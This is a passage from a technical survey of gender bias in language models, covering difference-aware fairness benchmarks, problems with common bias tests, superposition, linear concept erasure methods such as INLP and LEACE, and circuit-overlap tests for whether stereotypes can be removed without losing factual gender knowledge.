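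They then built eight benchmarks, four descriptive and four normative, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each benchmark, 1,000 questions have a particular group as the correct answer, and for the other 1,000 the correct answer is to treat the groups the same. The first score, DiffAware, is the share of the first 1,000 questions for which the model picks the right group. The second, CtxtAware, is A/(A + W), where A is the number of those correct picks and W is the number of equal-treatment questions for which the model wrongly picks a group. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores a perfect 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

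Of ten models from 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored highest on older fairness benchmarks, at 0.95 or more, but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware but not higher DiffAware. Instructions to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. With such instructions, some models' answers changed from correctly stating that women were overrepresented in an occupation to stating that neither sex was. Instructions to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

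The problem persists in newer models. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the four normative benchmarks on ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna. On questions about affirmative action in employment, GPT-5.6-Luna's DiffAware was 77% by default. When they asked it to reconsider its answers, mostly with an instruction to avoid bias, the average fell to 25%.

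Zhang and colleagues think that models recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. So they had models first decide whether group membership mattered and then answer. This raised GPT-5.6-Luna's DiffAware on the same questions to 90%, but its overall accuracy dropped from 60% to 52%. Since half of the questions call for equal treatment, its accuracy on that half must have fallen from about 44% to about 14%. In the first step, the model decided that group membership mattered in 97% of cases, so the extra step mostly made it say "different" more often.

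Both studies mix questions about gender with questions about race, religion and other attributes, and neither reports separate scores for gender. The normative answers are also disputable, especially on affirmative action, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose benchmarks whose values they share. Still, the results show that a model can look fairer on a standard test while getting facts about groups wrong.

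### What the benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks are common in work on gender bias, and each measures something different. Van der Wal (2026), in *Taking a Step Back*, describes them as follows:

- WinoBias tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to, in sentences like "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient". The model is biased if it does better when the answer fits the stereotype.
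- StereoSet offers three ways to fill a gap, as in "Girls tend to be more soft/determined/fish than boys". The model is biased if it prefers the stereotyped word to the anti-stereotyped one, and the meaningless word checks that it can handle English at all.
- CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of two nearly identical sentences, for instance about a discovery that nobody would expect from a "female" or a "male" astrophysicist. The model is biased if it tends to prefer the stereotyped version.

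WinoBias is closest to the relevance definition, at least in sentences where the syntax determines whom the pronoun refers to, which makes the stereotype irrelevant. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs use something like an equal-split reference, since an unbiased model would have no overall preference for stereotypes. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model still handles the gender of words like "sister" correctly, which GKnow and DiFair are meant to test.

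If bias measures all measured one construct, their scores should correlate at least moderately. Van der Wal cites four studies from 2021 and 2022 in which many bias measures that should agree showed no positive association. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, give a more consequential example. In one study, language models consistently matched surgeons with names like John and nurses with names like Emily. In another, a model gave equal scores to CVs of similar quality from men and women. Morehouse and colleagues suggest treating such conflicts as clues to when a bias appears. The results are also compatible if "bias" means something different in each study. Matching names to jobs shows an association that isn't part of the words' meanings, while equal CV scores suggest that the model doesn't use the association where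 it is irrelevant.

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, go further and argue that each pairing of a dataset with a metric defines gender bias differently. WinoBias sentences, for example, can also be used to compare sentence probabilities or to measure distances between internal representations. In one experiment, they kept the model fixed and changed only the test set. They trained a classifier to predict people's occupations from short biographies, in a dataset where over 90% of the nurses are women. For each occupation, they computed the gap in precision between women and men, where precision for nurses, for example, is the share of people labelled as nurses who are nurses. The correlation between this gap and the share of women in the occupation was 0.71. After they balanced the test set so that every occupation had as many women as men, the correlation was −0.80 or −0.89,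 depending on the balancing method.

The likely reason is that precision depends on how many real nurses are in the data. The original data has so many female nurses that most women labelled as nurses are nurses. With equal numbers of female and male nurses, the classifier's tendency to label women as nurses shows up as extra mistakes about women. The gap between women and men in the share of real nurses that the classifier finds does not depend on the mix in this way, and its correlation hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.75. Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced test sets, which are also a choice of reference.

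In 2020, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues complained that many papers on bias in language technology never adequately define bias. In 2021 they published an inventory of faults in bias benchmarks. Van der Wal cites their work and a later study as evidence that CrowS-Pairs contains annotation errors and sentences whose stereotypes are unclear. The StereoSet sentence about girls uses "more soft" where English speakers say "softer", so a model that prefers good English will look less biased on it.

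### Bias as a latent construct

Van der Wal responds to these problems by treating model bias as a latent (unobserved) construct, like anxiety in psychology. Researchers can then disagree about what bias means, as long as they state which construct they intend to measure and test their measure against it.

Some of those tests have gone badly. CrowS-Pairs scores varied a lot between copies of the Pythia language models that differed only in the random seed for training. Either the benchmark is unreliable or the copies learned different amounts of bias, and the scores alone can't show which. Small models may also look unbiased merely because they don't understand the question and so answer at random.

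Gender bias may also have more than one part. Van der Wal distinguishes stereotypes about particular roles from a tendency to assume that people are male unless told otherwise. After "nurse", the stereotype favours "she" and the assumption that people are male favours "he", so a model with both could give the two pronouns equal probability and appear unbiased.

Van der Wal calls discriminant validity "divergent validity" and illustrates it in the thesis with grammatical gender. The German word for a nurse, "Krankenschwester", is grammatically feminine. A high correlation between a bias measure and a measure of grammatical gender is a fault only if the researchers don't count grammatical gender as part of gender bias. They also have to decide whether factual gender is part of gender bias before an overlap between "sister" and "nurse" can count against a measure. Van der Wal also accepts, as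 evidence for a measure, that removing the elements it flags makes a model's behaviour less biased. As with any ablation, that evidence is weak without a test on words like "sister".

### Lines that a network need not contain

The word-meaning definition distinguishes gender-specific words from all others, and a network could plausibly represent that distinction. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate their 218 gender-specific words from the rest of the vocabulary, and it was about 95% accurate when they gave both classes equal weight. But most of the other words have little to do with gender, so this was easier than separating "sister" from "nurse".

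The other definitions depend on more than which words are involved. One compares the model's output with a reference distribution. The example model's 88% for "she" is a large bias if the reference is an equal split and almost none if it is the labour market, so the verdict can change while the weights stay the same. Another depends on relevance to the task, so the same association between nurses and women is knowledge in an answer about the workforce and bias in a hiring decision. A network can store the association once and use it in both cases without representing that one use is illegitimate.

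Some networks may represent such norms to a degree. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.6-Luna which affirmative action questions called for different treatment, its accuracy rose from 52% to 86%, so it could apply the distinction once told but was bad at drawing it unaided. Similar help made little difference on the two benchmarks about harmful statements. In seven smaller models, Zhang and colleagues found neurons whose activity depended on whether the prompt contained the label for equal or for different treatment. Switching off 100 of these per layer lowered accuracy by 14 points on questions that called for different treatment and by 20 points on those that called for equal treatment, against at most 1.4 points for random neurons. But they found the neurons by changing that label, so the neurons may represent the instruction rather than the model's own judgement. A search for components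 can find what connects "nurse" to "she", but it can find the norm that makes this connection a bias only if the model represents that norm.

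## Why removing a component can remove a wanted ability too

Suppose researchers switch off one component of a language model, and "she" becomes less likely after both "The nurse is nice, isn't" and "The sister is nice, isn't". Both completions evidently depend on the component, but there are at least three possible reasons:

1. Superposed signals: the component carries one signal for stereotype and another for meaning. A finer unit, such as a direction, can separate them.
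2. A shared variable: the component carries a single signal for gender, which later parts of the network use for different purposes. Cutting the connection to one of those parts separates the purposes.
3. A single scale: the network stores how strongly each noun goes with "she", and "sister" just has a higher value than "nurse". The network has no boundary between meaning and stereotype, so no component or direction separates them.

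One ablation can't show whether gender bias and gender knowledge are two superposed signals or a single scale. If they are superposed, researchers should look for a finer unit that separates them, but if there is only a single scale, no tool will find such a unit.

### Superposed signals

A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Under superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more concepts. The concepts then interfere with each other, but this does little harm as long as few are active at once. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a tiny network to store 400 features with only 30 neurons. When every feature mattered at the same time, the network used one neuron for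 each of 30 features and mostly failed on the rest. When features were rarer, it stored three features in two neurons, or four in three.

Switching off a neuron damages every concept it helps represent. Suppose two neurons represent stereotype strength s and meaning strength m. The first neuron's activation is s + m, and the second's is s − m. Later layers can recover s as half the sum of the activations and m as half the difference. For "sister", let s and m both be 1, so the activations are 2 and 0. Switching off the first neuron makes both activations 0, so the model loses both the stereotype and the meaning. A researcher who knows the directions that represent s and m can instead subtract s from both activations, which leaves m and −m and preserves the meaning exactly.

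This example has as many neurons as concepts. With more concepts than neurons, the directions can't all be at right angles, so removing one also removes part of another. If the cosine between two directions is 0.1, removing one removes 1% of the other's squared length. For three concepts evenly spaced in two neurons, the cosine is −0.5 and the loss is 25%.

Several studies from late 2026 suggest that neurons mix unrelated concepts less often than many researchers had thought. Cammarata's October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two poles. It estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. The exact figures depend on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues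 (2026) studied a related model and found that most neurons have a single role or one dominant role, though some are genuinely mixed.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker and one about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

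These findings make it less likely that signals for gender bias and something unrelated, such as arithmetic, are superposed in one neuron, but gender bias and gender knowledge are closely related and could still share one. A neuron that responds to "sister", "queen" and "nurse" and promotes "she" would count as having one main function. Cammarata describes how neurons start detecting related things during training, such as one that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". A neuron for female relatives could plausibly come to respond to nurses in the same way. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also found that neuron-level circuits overlap only between closely related tasks, and predicting pronouns after "nurse" is very similar to predicting them after "sister". So if most neurons have one main function, a shared variable or a single scale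 becomes a more likely explanation for the overlap.

The findings also provide little evidence about attention heads, where Chintam and colleagues looked for gender bias. Heads write to the residual stream, where Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, does expect something like superposition. Even if each neuron had a clear function, a behaviour could still depend on many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured what share of neurons 23 models must keep active on each token to hold the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

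### A shared variable

A network may represent a person's gender with one variable and use it in several places. One later component might use it to choose a pronoun, and another to rate a CV. Ablating the variable would damage both abilities, but cutting only its connection to the CV rating would leave pronoun choice intact. This narrower cut fits the definition of gender bias as gender affecting a task where it is irrelevant.

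Two tasks can share most of their components and still differ in a few connections. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied two such tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it should predict "Matthew". In the other, it reads about three objects of different colours and must name the colour of one. For each task, they picked out the 2% of attention heads that mattered most. Of the 32 heads important for at least one task, 25 (78%) were important for both.

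Both tasks involve noticing a repeated word and copying a different word from earlier in the text. The same late heads, called mover heads, do the copying. In the name task, three inhibition heads keep the mover heads from attending to the repeated name, "Robert". In the colour task, three content gatherer heads bring in information about which object the question refers to, so that the mover heads attend to the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy on the colour task fell from 49.6% to 35%, which is close to guessing among three colours. Doing the same to three random heads left accuracy at 49.9%. Blocking the content gatherers should do little harm to the name task, because they are not among the important heads for it.

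The remaining seven heads suggest that the two tasks can be separated, even though their lists of heads have a similarity of 0.78, which is strong agreement by the measure in the Mechanistic Validity catalogue. So even if the circuits for "nurse" and "sister" overlap heavily, a few connections could still serve only one of them. Different tasks don't always share heads, either. Merullo and colleagues note that in GPT-2 small, a circuit for a number comparison task shares essentially no heads with the circuit for the name task.

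However, the model uses the gender of both "nurse" and "sister" to choose "she", so cutting a connection after the shared variable would affect both. To separate them, researchers would need a difference before the shared part, as with the heads that feed the mover heads. For example, "sister" might get its gender from its word embedding and "nurse" from an MLP block a few layers later, with one head carrying both to the end of the prompt. Researchers could then cut the connection from the MLP block to the head and leave the head in place. If both nouns get their gender from the same source in the same form, there is no such connection to cut.

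### A single scale

Suppose each noun's position along one direction is the log-odds of "she" against "he". For log-odds x, the probability of "she" out of the two pronouns is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If "sister" has log-odds of 4 and "nurse" has log-odds of 1.5, the probability of "she" is 0.98 for "sister" and 0.82 for "nurse".

To reduce the bias, a researcher scales the direction to a fifth of its original size. "Nurse" then has log-odds of 0.3 and a probability of 0.57, close to an equal split. But "sister" has log-odds of 0.8 and a probability of 0.69, so the model would choose "he" for a sister almost a third of the time. The probability has fallen by 29 percentage points for "sister" and only 24 for "nurse". No other scaling factor separates the two words better, because the log-odds of "sister" remain 2.7 times those of "nurse" until both reach zero.

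Steering doesn't help either, because it can reduce one stereotype while making another worse. Subtracting 1.5 from every noun's log-odds of "she" brings the probability of "she" to 0.50 for "nurse" and leaves it at 0.92 for "sister". But if "pilot" starts at log-odds of −1.5, the same subtraction lowers its probability from 0.18 to 0.05, which strengthens the stereotype about pilots.

A threshold is more promising. A researcher could set all log-odds between −2 and 2 to zero and leave the rest unchanged, so that "nurse" goes to 0.50 and "sister" stays at 0.98. But this separates associations by strength, which only partly matches the distinction between stereotype and meaning. If "nanny" had log-odds of 2.5 and "abbess", a rarer word, had 1.8, the threshold would keep the stereotype that nannies are women and remove the fact that abbesses are. The method works only to the extent that words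 with factual gender have stronger associations than all others. The researcher also has to supply the boundary, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues supplied their list of gender-specific words.

Real networks may not respond to a direction in such a regular way. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four strengths. Scaling a gender direction to a fifth of its strength might do something other than weaken gender, so researchers have to check the effect on both nouns at every strength they use.

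### A second direction for meaning

Now suppose that the network also has a separate direction for gender by definition. "Nurse" has 1.5 along the association direction and 0 along the definitional one. "Sister" has 1.5 and 2.5. If the log-odds of "she" are the sum of the two numbers, both words start with the same probabilities as before, but scaling the association direction now has a different effect on "sister":

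| Share of association kept | "nurse" | "sister" with a single scale | "sister" with a second direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 1/5 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Removing the association direction completely makes the model's prediction for "nurse" neutral and lowers its prediction for "sister" by only 6 points. Removing the definitional direction instead lowers the prediction for "sister" to 0.82 and leaves "nurse" unchanged. Before anything is removed, a network with one direction makes the same predictions for these words as a network with two, so nobody could tell from the outputs alone which kind it is.

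The second direction makes selective removal possible, but researchers still have to find the right direction to remove. They usually estimate it from labeled examples. Methods called linear concept erasure then use this estimate to remove the direction.

### Linear concept erasure

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced an early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Researchers train a linear classifier to predict a label such as gender from a set of vectors, then project the vectors to remove the direction the classifier used. They repeat this with a new classifier on the projected vectors until the classifiers can no longer predict the label.

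Each round of INLP deletes more of the representation. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP on gender with a single projection based on the difference between the two groups' averages. The single projection prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well and disturbed the remaining space less. INLP scored better on a common test of bias in word embeddings. But adding random projections after the single projection, or after the first eight rounds of INLP, improved the scores similarly, so the extra rounds were probably not finding subtler forms of bias. This also casts doubt on the test, since deleting random directions shouldn't count as debiasing.

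*LEACE* (2023) describes a method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure, which removes all linear information about a label with the smallest possible change to the vectors. Its target is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the label can beat a constant guess. For a vector X and a label Z, *LEACE* proves that the following conditions are equivalent:

- X linearly guards Z.
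- A constant guess achieves the lowest loss of any linear predictor, for every convex loss function.
- The average of X is the same in every class of Z.
- Every component of X has zero covariance with Z.
- Every linear classifier on X gives the same average output for every class.

If all classes have the same average vector, a linear predictor with a convex loss can't do better than giving every example the same output. This is because its average output for a class equals its output for the class's average vector, and its average loss on the class can't be lower than if every example were at that average.

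The formula for the edit is r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]). W is a whitening transformation, which makes the data's dimensions uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. P projects onto the part of the whitened space that covaries with the label Z, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The edit therefore subtracts the part of each vector that is linearly related to the label.

LEACE removes much less than INLP. To erase part-of-speech information from one layer of the language model BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, whereas LEACE removed 17. The methods also led to different conclusions about the model, since INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE did the most at layer 11. The INLP result may reflect the loss of hundreds of dimensions more than the loss of part-of-speech information.

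In another experiment, LEACE erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, and a classifier then predicted each person's profession. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between how often it identified women's and men's professions correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, about 80% of its original size. LEACE prevents linear classifiers from predicting gender, a property called linear guardedness, but it does not make a profession classifier equally accurate for women and men.

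### Erasing one of two correlated labels

LEACE's guarantee concerns averages over all the examples with a given label, and this can have odd effects when the label is correlated with something worth keeping. Take the network with two directions and four equally common nouns, where "brother" and "pilot" mirror "sister" and "nurse":

| Noun | Association | Definition | "She" before | "She" after LEACE |
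|---|---|---|---|---|
| sister | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| nurse | 1.5 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| pilot | −1.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| brother | −1.5 | −2.5 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Here the label puts "sister" and "nurse" in one group and "pilot" and "brother" in the other. In this small example, LEACE amounts to subtracting each group's average from its members. The average for the female group is (1.5, 1.25), which leaves "sister" at (0, 1.25) and "nurse" at (0, −1.25). Both groups now average zero, so the guarantee holds. But "nurse" is now identical to "brother", and the model predicts that nurses are men and pilots are women.

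Fitting LEACE only on "nurse" and "pilot" works much better. Those two words differ only in association, so LEACE removes only the association direction, and "nurse" goes to 0.50 while "sister" stays at 0.92. This wouldn't work with a single scale, because the direction that separates "nurse" from "pilot" would also separate "sister" from "brother".

The problem is general. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider a wanted label W and an unwanted label Z that are correlated. They prove that a representation cannot have all three of these properties:

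- It has no linear information about Z overall.
- It has no linear information about Z among examples with the same value of W.
- It still has linear information about W.

Suppose a linear score separates the two classes of W by d points, whatever the value of Z. Let β be the share of Z = 1 examples with W = 1, minus the share of Z = 0 examples with W = 1. All else equal, the average score is then βd higher for Z = 1 than for Z = 0. Guardedness requires equal averages, so the score has to be βd lower for Z = 1 among examples with the same W. So either d is zero and the score is useless for W, or the score contains information about Z within each class of W.

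He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The wanted label was a collapsed lung, and the unwanted one was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so β was 0.77. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. A patient with both a tube and a collapsed lung also becomes hard to distinguish from one with neither, because their scores differ by only d − 0.77d, or 0.23d.

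Their alternative is to remove only the information about Z that remains among examples with the same value of W. Z can still be partly predicted overall, because the diagnosis helps predict the tube. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. The equivalent for gender is to fit the eraser on words without factual gender, as with "nurse" and "pilot" above.

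*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) instead erases one label while holding the representation's covariance with another label fixed, and reports some success in changing stereotypes while keeping factual gender. He and colleagues note that this is possible only if the two labels covary with the representation along different directions. If there is only a single scale, factual and stereotypical gender covary with the representation along the same direction, so no such edit exists.

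### The cost of removing gender altogether

A more powerful eraser wouldn't solve the problem, because if the right answer depends on gender, a model with no information about gender has to make mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove a minimum for these errors in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a prediction is statistically independent of group membership, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the correct answer is "yes". Any prediction made only from a representation that is independent of gender is also independent of gender, so the bound applies whatever method produced the representation.

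Let the two groups' base rates be p and q. Since the prediction is independent of the group, it is "yes" at the same rate r in both. At least a fraction |p − r| of the first group's predictions must then be wrong, and at least |q − r| of the second group's. These two fractions add up to at least |p − q|, so the two error rates do too.

For factual gender, the groups are nouns like "sister" and nouns like "brother", and the label is whether "she" is correct. The base rates are 1 and 0, so if a model's predictions are independent of gender, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least 1, however large the model is. For example, always predicting "she" gives error rates of 0 and 1, and choosing "she" or "he" with equal probability gives an error rate of one half on both groups.

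Removing gender forces much less error on some other tasks. Suppose that 4% of women and 0.5% of men in a dataset are nurses, and a model has to predict who is a nurse. The bound on the summed error rates is then only 0.035. This may partly explain why erasing gender from the biographies reduced accuracy so little, although LEACE removes only linear information and so doesn't guarantee independence from gender. A debiasing method can do well on such a task and still ruin the model's ability to use "sister" correctly.

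Overall accuracy can also hide the damage, because it weights groups by size, while the bound weights them equally. If a test had 95 nouns like "brother" and 5 like "sister", a model that always predicted "he" would be 95% accurate. Zhao and Gordon point out that at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the gap, or 50% for factual gender.

The bound applies only to predictions that are independent of gender altogether, so it does not imply that removing stereotypes must damage a model's knowledge of factual gender. A model can be neutral about nurses and still distinguish sisters from brothers if it has some way to tell stereotyped words from words that are gendered by definition.

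### Bias that survives removal

Removing a component can also leave bias behind. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested two sets of debiased word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues made the first by setting the gender component of neutral words to zero. The second, GN-GloVe, is trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can then drop.

Gonen and Goldberg used the original embeddings to pick the 500 most female-biased and the 500 most male-biased words, leaving out words with factual gender. They then used an algorithm to sort the debiased vectors for these words into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy for the embeddings from Bolukbasi and colleagues and 85.6% for GN-GloVe. Before debiasing, the figures were 99.9% and 100%.

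In another test, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and had it predict the original bias of 4,000 others. It was 88.9% accurate on the debiased embeddings from Bolukbasi and colleagues and 96.5% accurate on GN-GloVe, compared with more than 98% before debiasing in both cases.

Words keep most of their neighbours after the gender direction is removed. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A system that screens CVs could therefore learn to prefer one cluster of words over another without using any explicitly gendered word. Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

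Some of what survives may not be bias, though. The most female-biased words in one of the embeddings included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "rookie" and "training camp". An embedding should presumably put words about clothing near each other and words about sport near each other. If women and men appear at different rates in texts on these subjects, an algorithm can recover a word's original gender bias from its subject alone. Erasing the information about a word's subject would erase part of its meaning, so bias and knowledge conflict outside the gender direction as well as along it.

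Newer methods have a similar problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A low bias score after an intervention could likewise mean that the model has lost the stereotype, lost the use of gender in general, or kept the stereotype in a form the score doesn't detect.

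## How to test whether two constructs are separable

To test whether gender bias and gender knowledge are separable, researchers have to measure both under the same interventions. Two constructs are separable if some intervention substantially changes one while leaving the other nearly unchanged. If every intervention tried on one also changes the other, they count as entangled, but that finding is always provisional because an untried intervention might separate them.

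The tests below are ordered from weakest to strongest. Comparing two lists of components takes little work once a search has produced them, but it is poor evidence of what an intervention would do. The strongest test requires two interventions with opposite effects.

### Overlap of components

Suppose a search has found one circuit for "nurse" and another for "sister". Their Jaccard similarity is J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the two circuits' sets of components or connections. Comparing J with the values for other pairs of tasks helps us judge whether it is high.

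In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether models keep formal skills, such as grammar, apart from functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts, as some neuroscientists believe the human brain does. One of the formal tasks tests factual gender. The model should predict "she" after "The heroine went home because", and the corrupted prompt replaces "heroine" with "hero". For each task, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

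The median similarity between two tasks was 0.11. It was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, and 0.11 for both pairs of functional tasks and mixed pairs. The one pair that stood out, at 0.43, was naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to. These are nearly the same task, so a similarity of 0.4 between the circuits for "nurse" and "sister" would already be high at this level of detail.

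The similarity expected by chance increases with the size of the circuits. Two random circuits that each contain a share f of the connections have an expected similarity of about f/(2 − f). The circuit for a task about coloured objects contained 3% of the connections, and two random circuits of that size would have an expected similarity of only 0.015. When Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits took up about 25% of the model, which raises the expected similarity to 0.14.

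They also give a formula for testing whether an overlap is significant. If two random circuits have a and b components out of N, the probability that they share exactly k is C(b, k) × C(N − b, a − k) / C(N, a), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Two random lists of ten heads out of 144 share four or more about 0.2% of the time.

A random circuit is a lenient baseline, though, because some components matter for every task. In all five models, every MLP block was in every circuit, and nearly all the connections common to all tasks ran from one MLP block to another. Hanna and colleagues call this an MLP backbone. Removing it shrank the circuits to half their size or less but only lowered the median similarity from 0.11 to 0.10. A better baseline for comparing the "nurse" and "sister" circuits is each circuit's overlap with the circuit for an unrelated task.

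Jaccard similarity can also understate an overlap when one circuit is much larger than the other. If A has 40 components and B has 10, J can't exceed 0.25, even if B lies entirely inside A, whereas recall, |A ∩ B| / |B|, would be 1. If a repair removes a stereotype circuit that lies inside a larger circuit for factual gender, it also removes part of the larger one. But small circuits can have high recall even when the tasks are unrelated. The circuit for "heroine" was small, and the circuits for most other tasks contained much of it, including tasks that have nothing to do with gender.

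Overlap between two circuits is weak evidence for or against separability, because it counts vital and marginal components equally. Two circuits can share most of their attention heads and still differ in the few that would allow a selective repair, as in the name and colour tasks that Merullo and colleagues studied.

### Overlap between tasks and between methods

A similarity between two tasks is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar the results of two search methods are for the same task. Li and Subramani measured both, so their results can be tested against the main condition of the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which is that measurements of one construct by two methods should agree more than measurements of two constructs by one method.

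The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B. The two search methods were EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP multiplies a similar difference in activations by another signal, which travels back through the network under rules that keep its total constant from layer to layer.

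For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of components. The task's circuit consists of the components that were in that top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this twice, once with whole heads and MLP blocks ("coarse" circuits) and once with individual MLP neurons.

| Average similarity | Coarse circuits | Neuron circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different methods | 0.23 | 0.16 |
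| Different tasks, both EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.12 or less |
| Different tasks, both RelP | about 0.38 | 0.12 or less |

The coarse circuits clearly fail the condition, because the circuits found for two unrelated tasks with EAP-IG are more alike than the circuits found for one task with two methods. We would therefore learn almost nothing about gender from finding a similarity of 0.56 between "nurse" and "sister" with EAP-IG.

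Much of the failure may come from how EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the average EAP-IG circuit. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so the top 10% is about 24 components. If two circuits each consist of 24 of the 26 blocks, they share at least 22, so their similarity is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the tasks are. In the Llama and Qwen models, where heads make up most of each circuit, the overlap between tasks comes to roughly 0.4. The overlap between methods in the Llama models ranges from 0.15 to 0.45 depending on the task, so the failure is less clear there.

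A preference for MLP blocks could be a quirk of the method, like the halo effect in ratings of schoolchildren. It could also reflect the size of the blocks, since one block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons and almost any behaviour will need some of them. Or the models may actually use many of the same components for different tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attended to whichever words the task depended on.

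Low agreement between the methods also contributes. On a given example, their component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, even though both methods use activation differences and a backward pass. Agreement might be even lower between methods that have less in common.

The neuron circuits narrowly pass the test. Agreement between methods exceeded 0.3 only for addition. Overlap between tasks was close to zero except between the two sets of science questions, where it was 0.35 to 0.56, depending on the model and method.

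### Cross-task faithfulness and the selectivity ratio

A stronger test is to run the circuit for one task on the prompts of another. The formula for faithfulness, F, stays the same, but the circuit's score and the full model's clean and corrupted scores all come from the second task.

Hanna and colleagues got a different result when they measured faithfulness across tasks instead of overlap. When one task was run on another task's circuit, median faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. Between a formal and a functional task it was only 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which task supplied the circuit. A clustering algorithm grouped all five formal tasks together, separate from the functional ones, when it used faithfulness but not when it used overlap. The grouping was clearer for circuits made of whole components or of neurons. One reason the two measures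 gave different results is that an important component raises faithfulness more than a marginal one does.

The absolute values are low. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.11 reproduces about a ninth of the other behaviour. The tasks may share more than a ninth of their mechanism, because a circuit can contain nearly everything a task needs and still fail if it lacks one connection. The score can also be too high if the circuit leaves out components that work against the second task.

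*Construct Validity*, a 2026 page of the Mechanistic Validity catalogue, turns cross-task faithfulness into a selectivity ratio:

S = (F on own task − F on related task) / F on own task

The page treats a ratio above 0.5 as strong specificity and one between 0 and 0.5 as moderate. A ratio near 0 means the circuit does both tasks equally well, and a negative ratio is a warning sign. According to the page, no published circuit paper reports the ratio.

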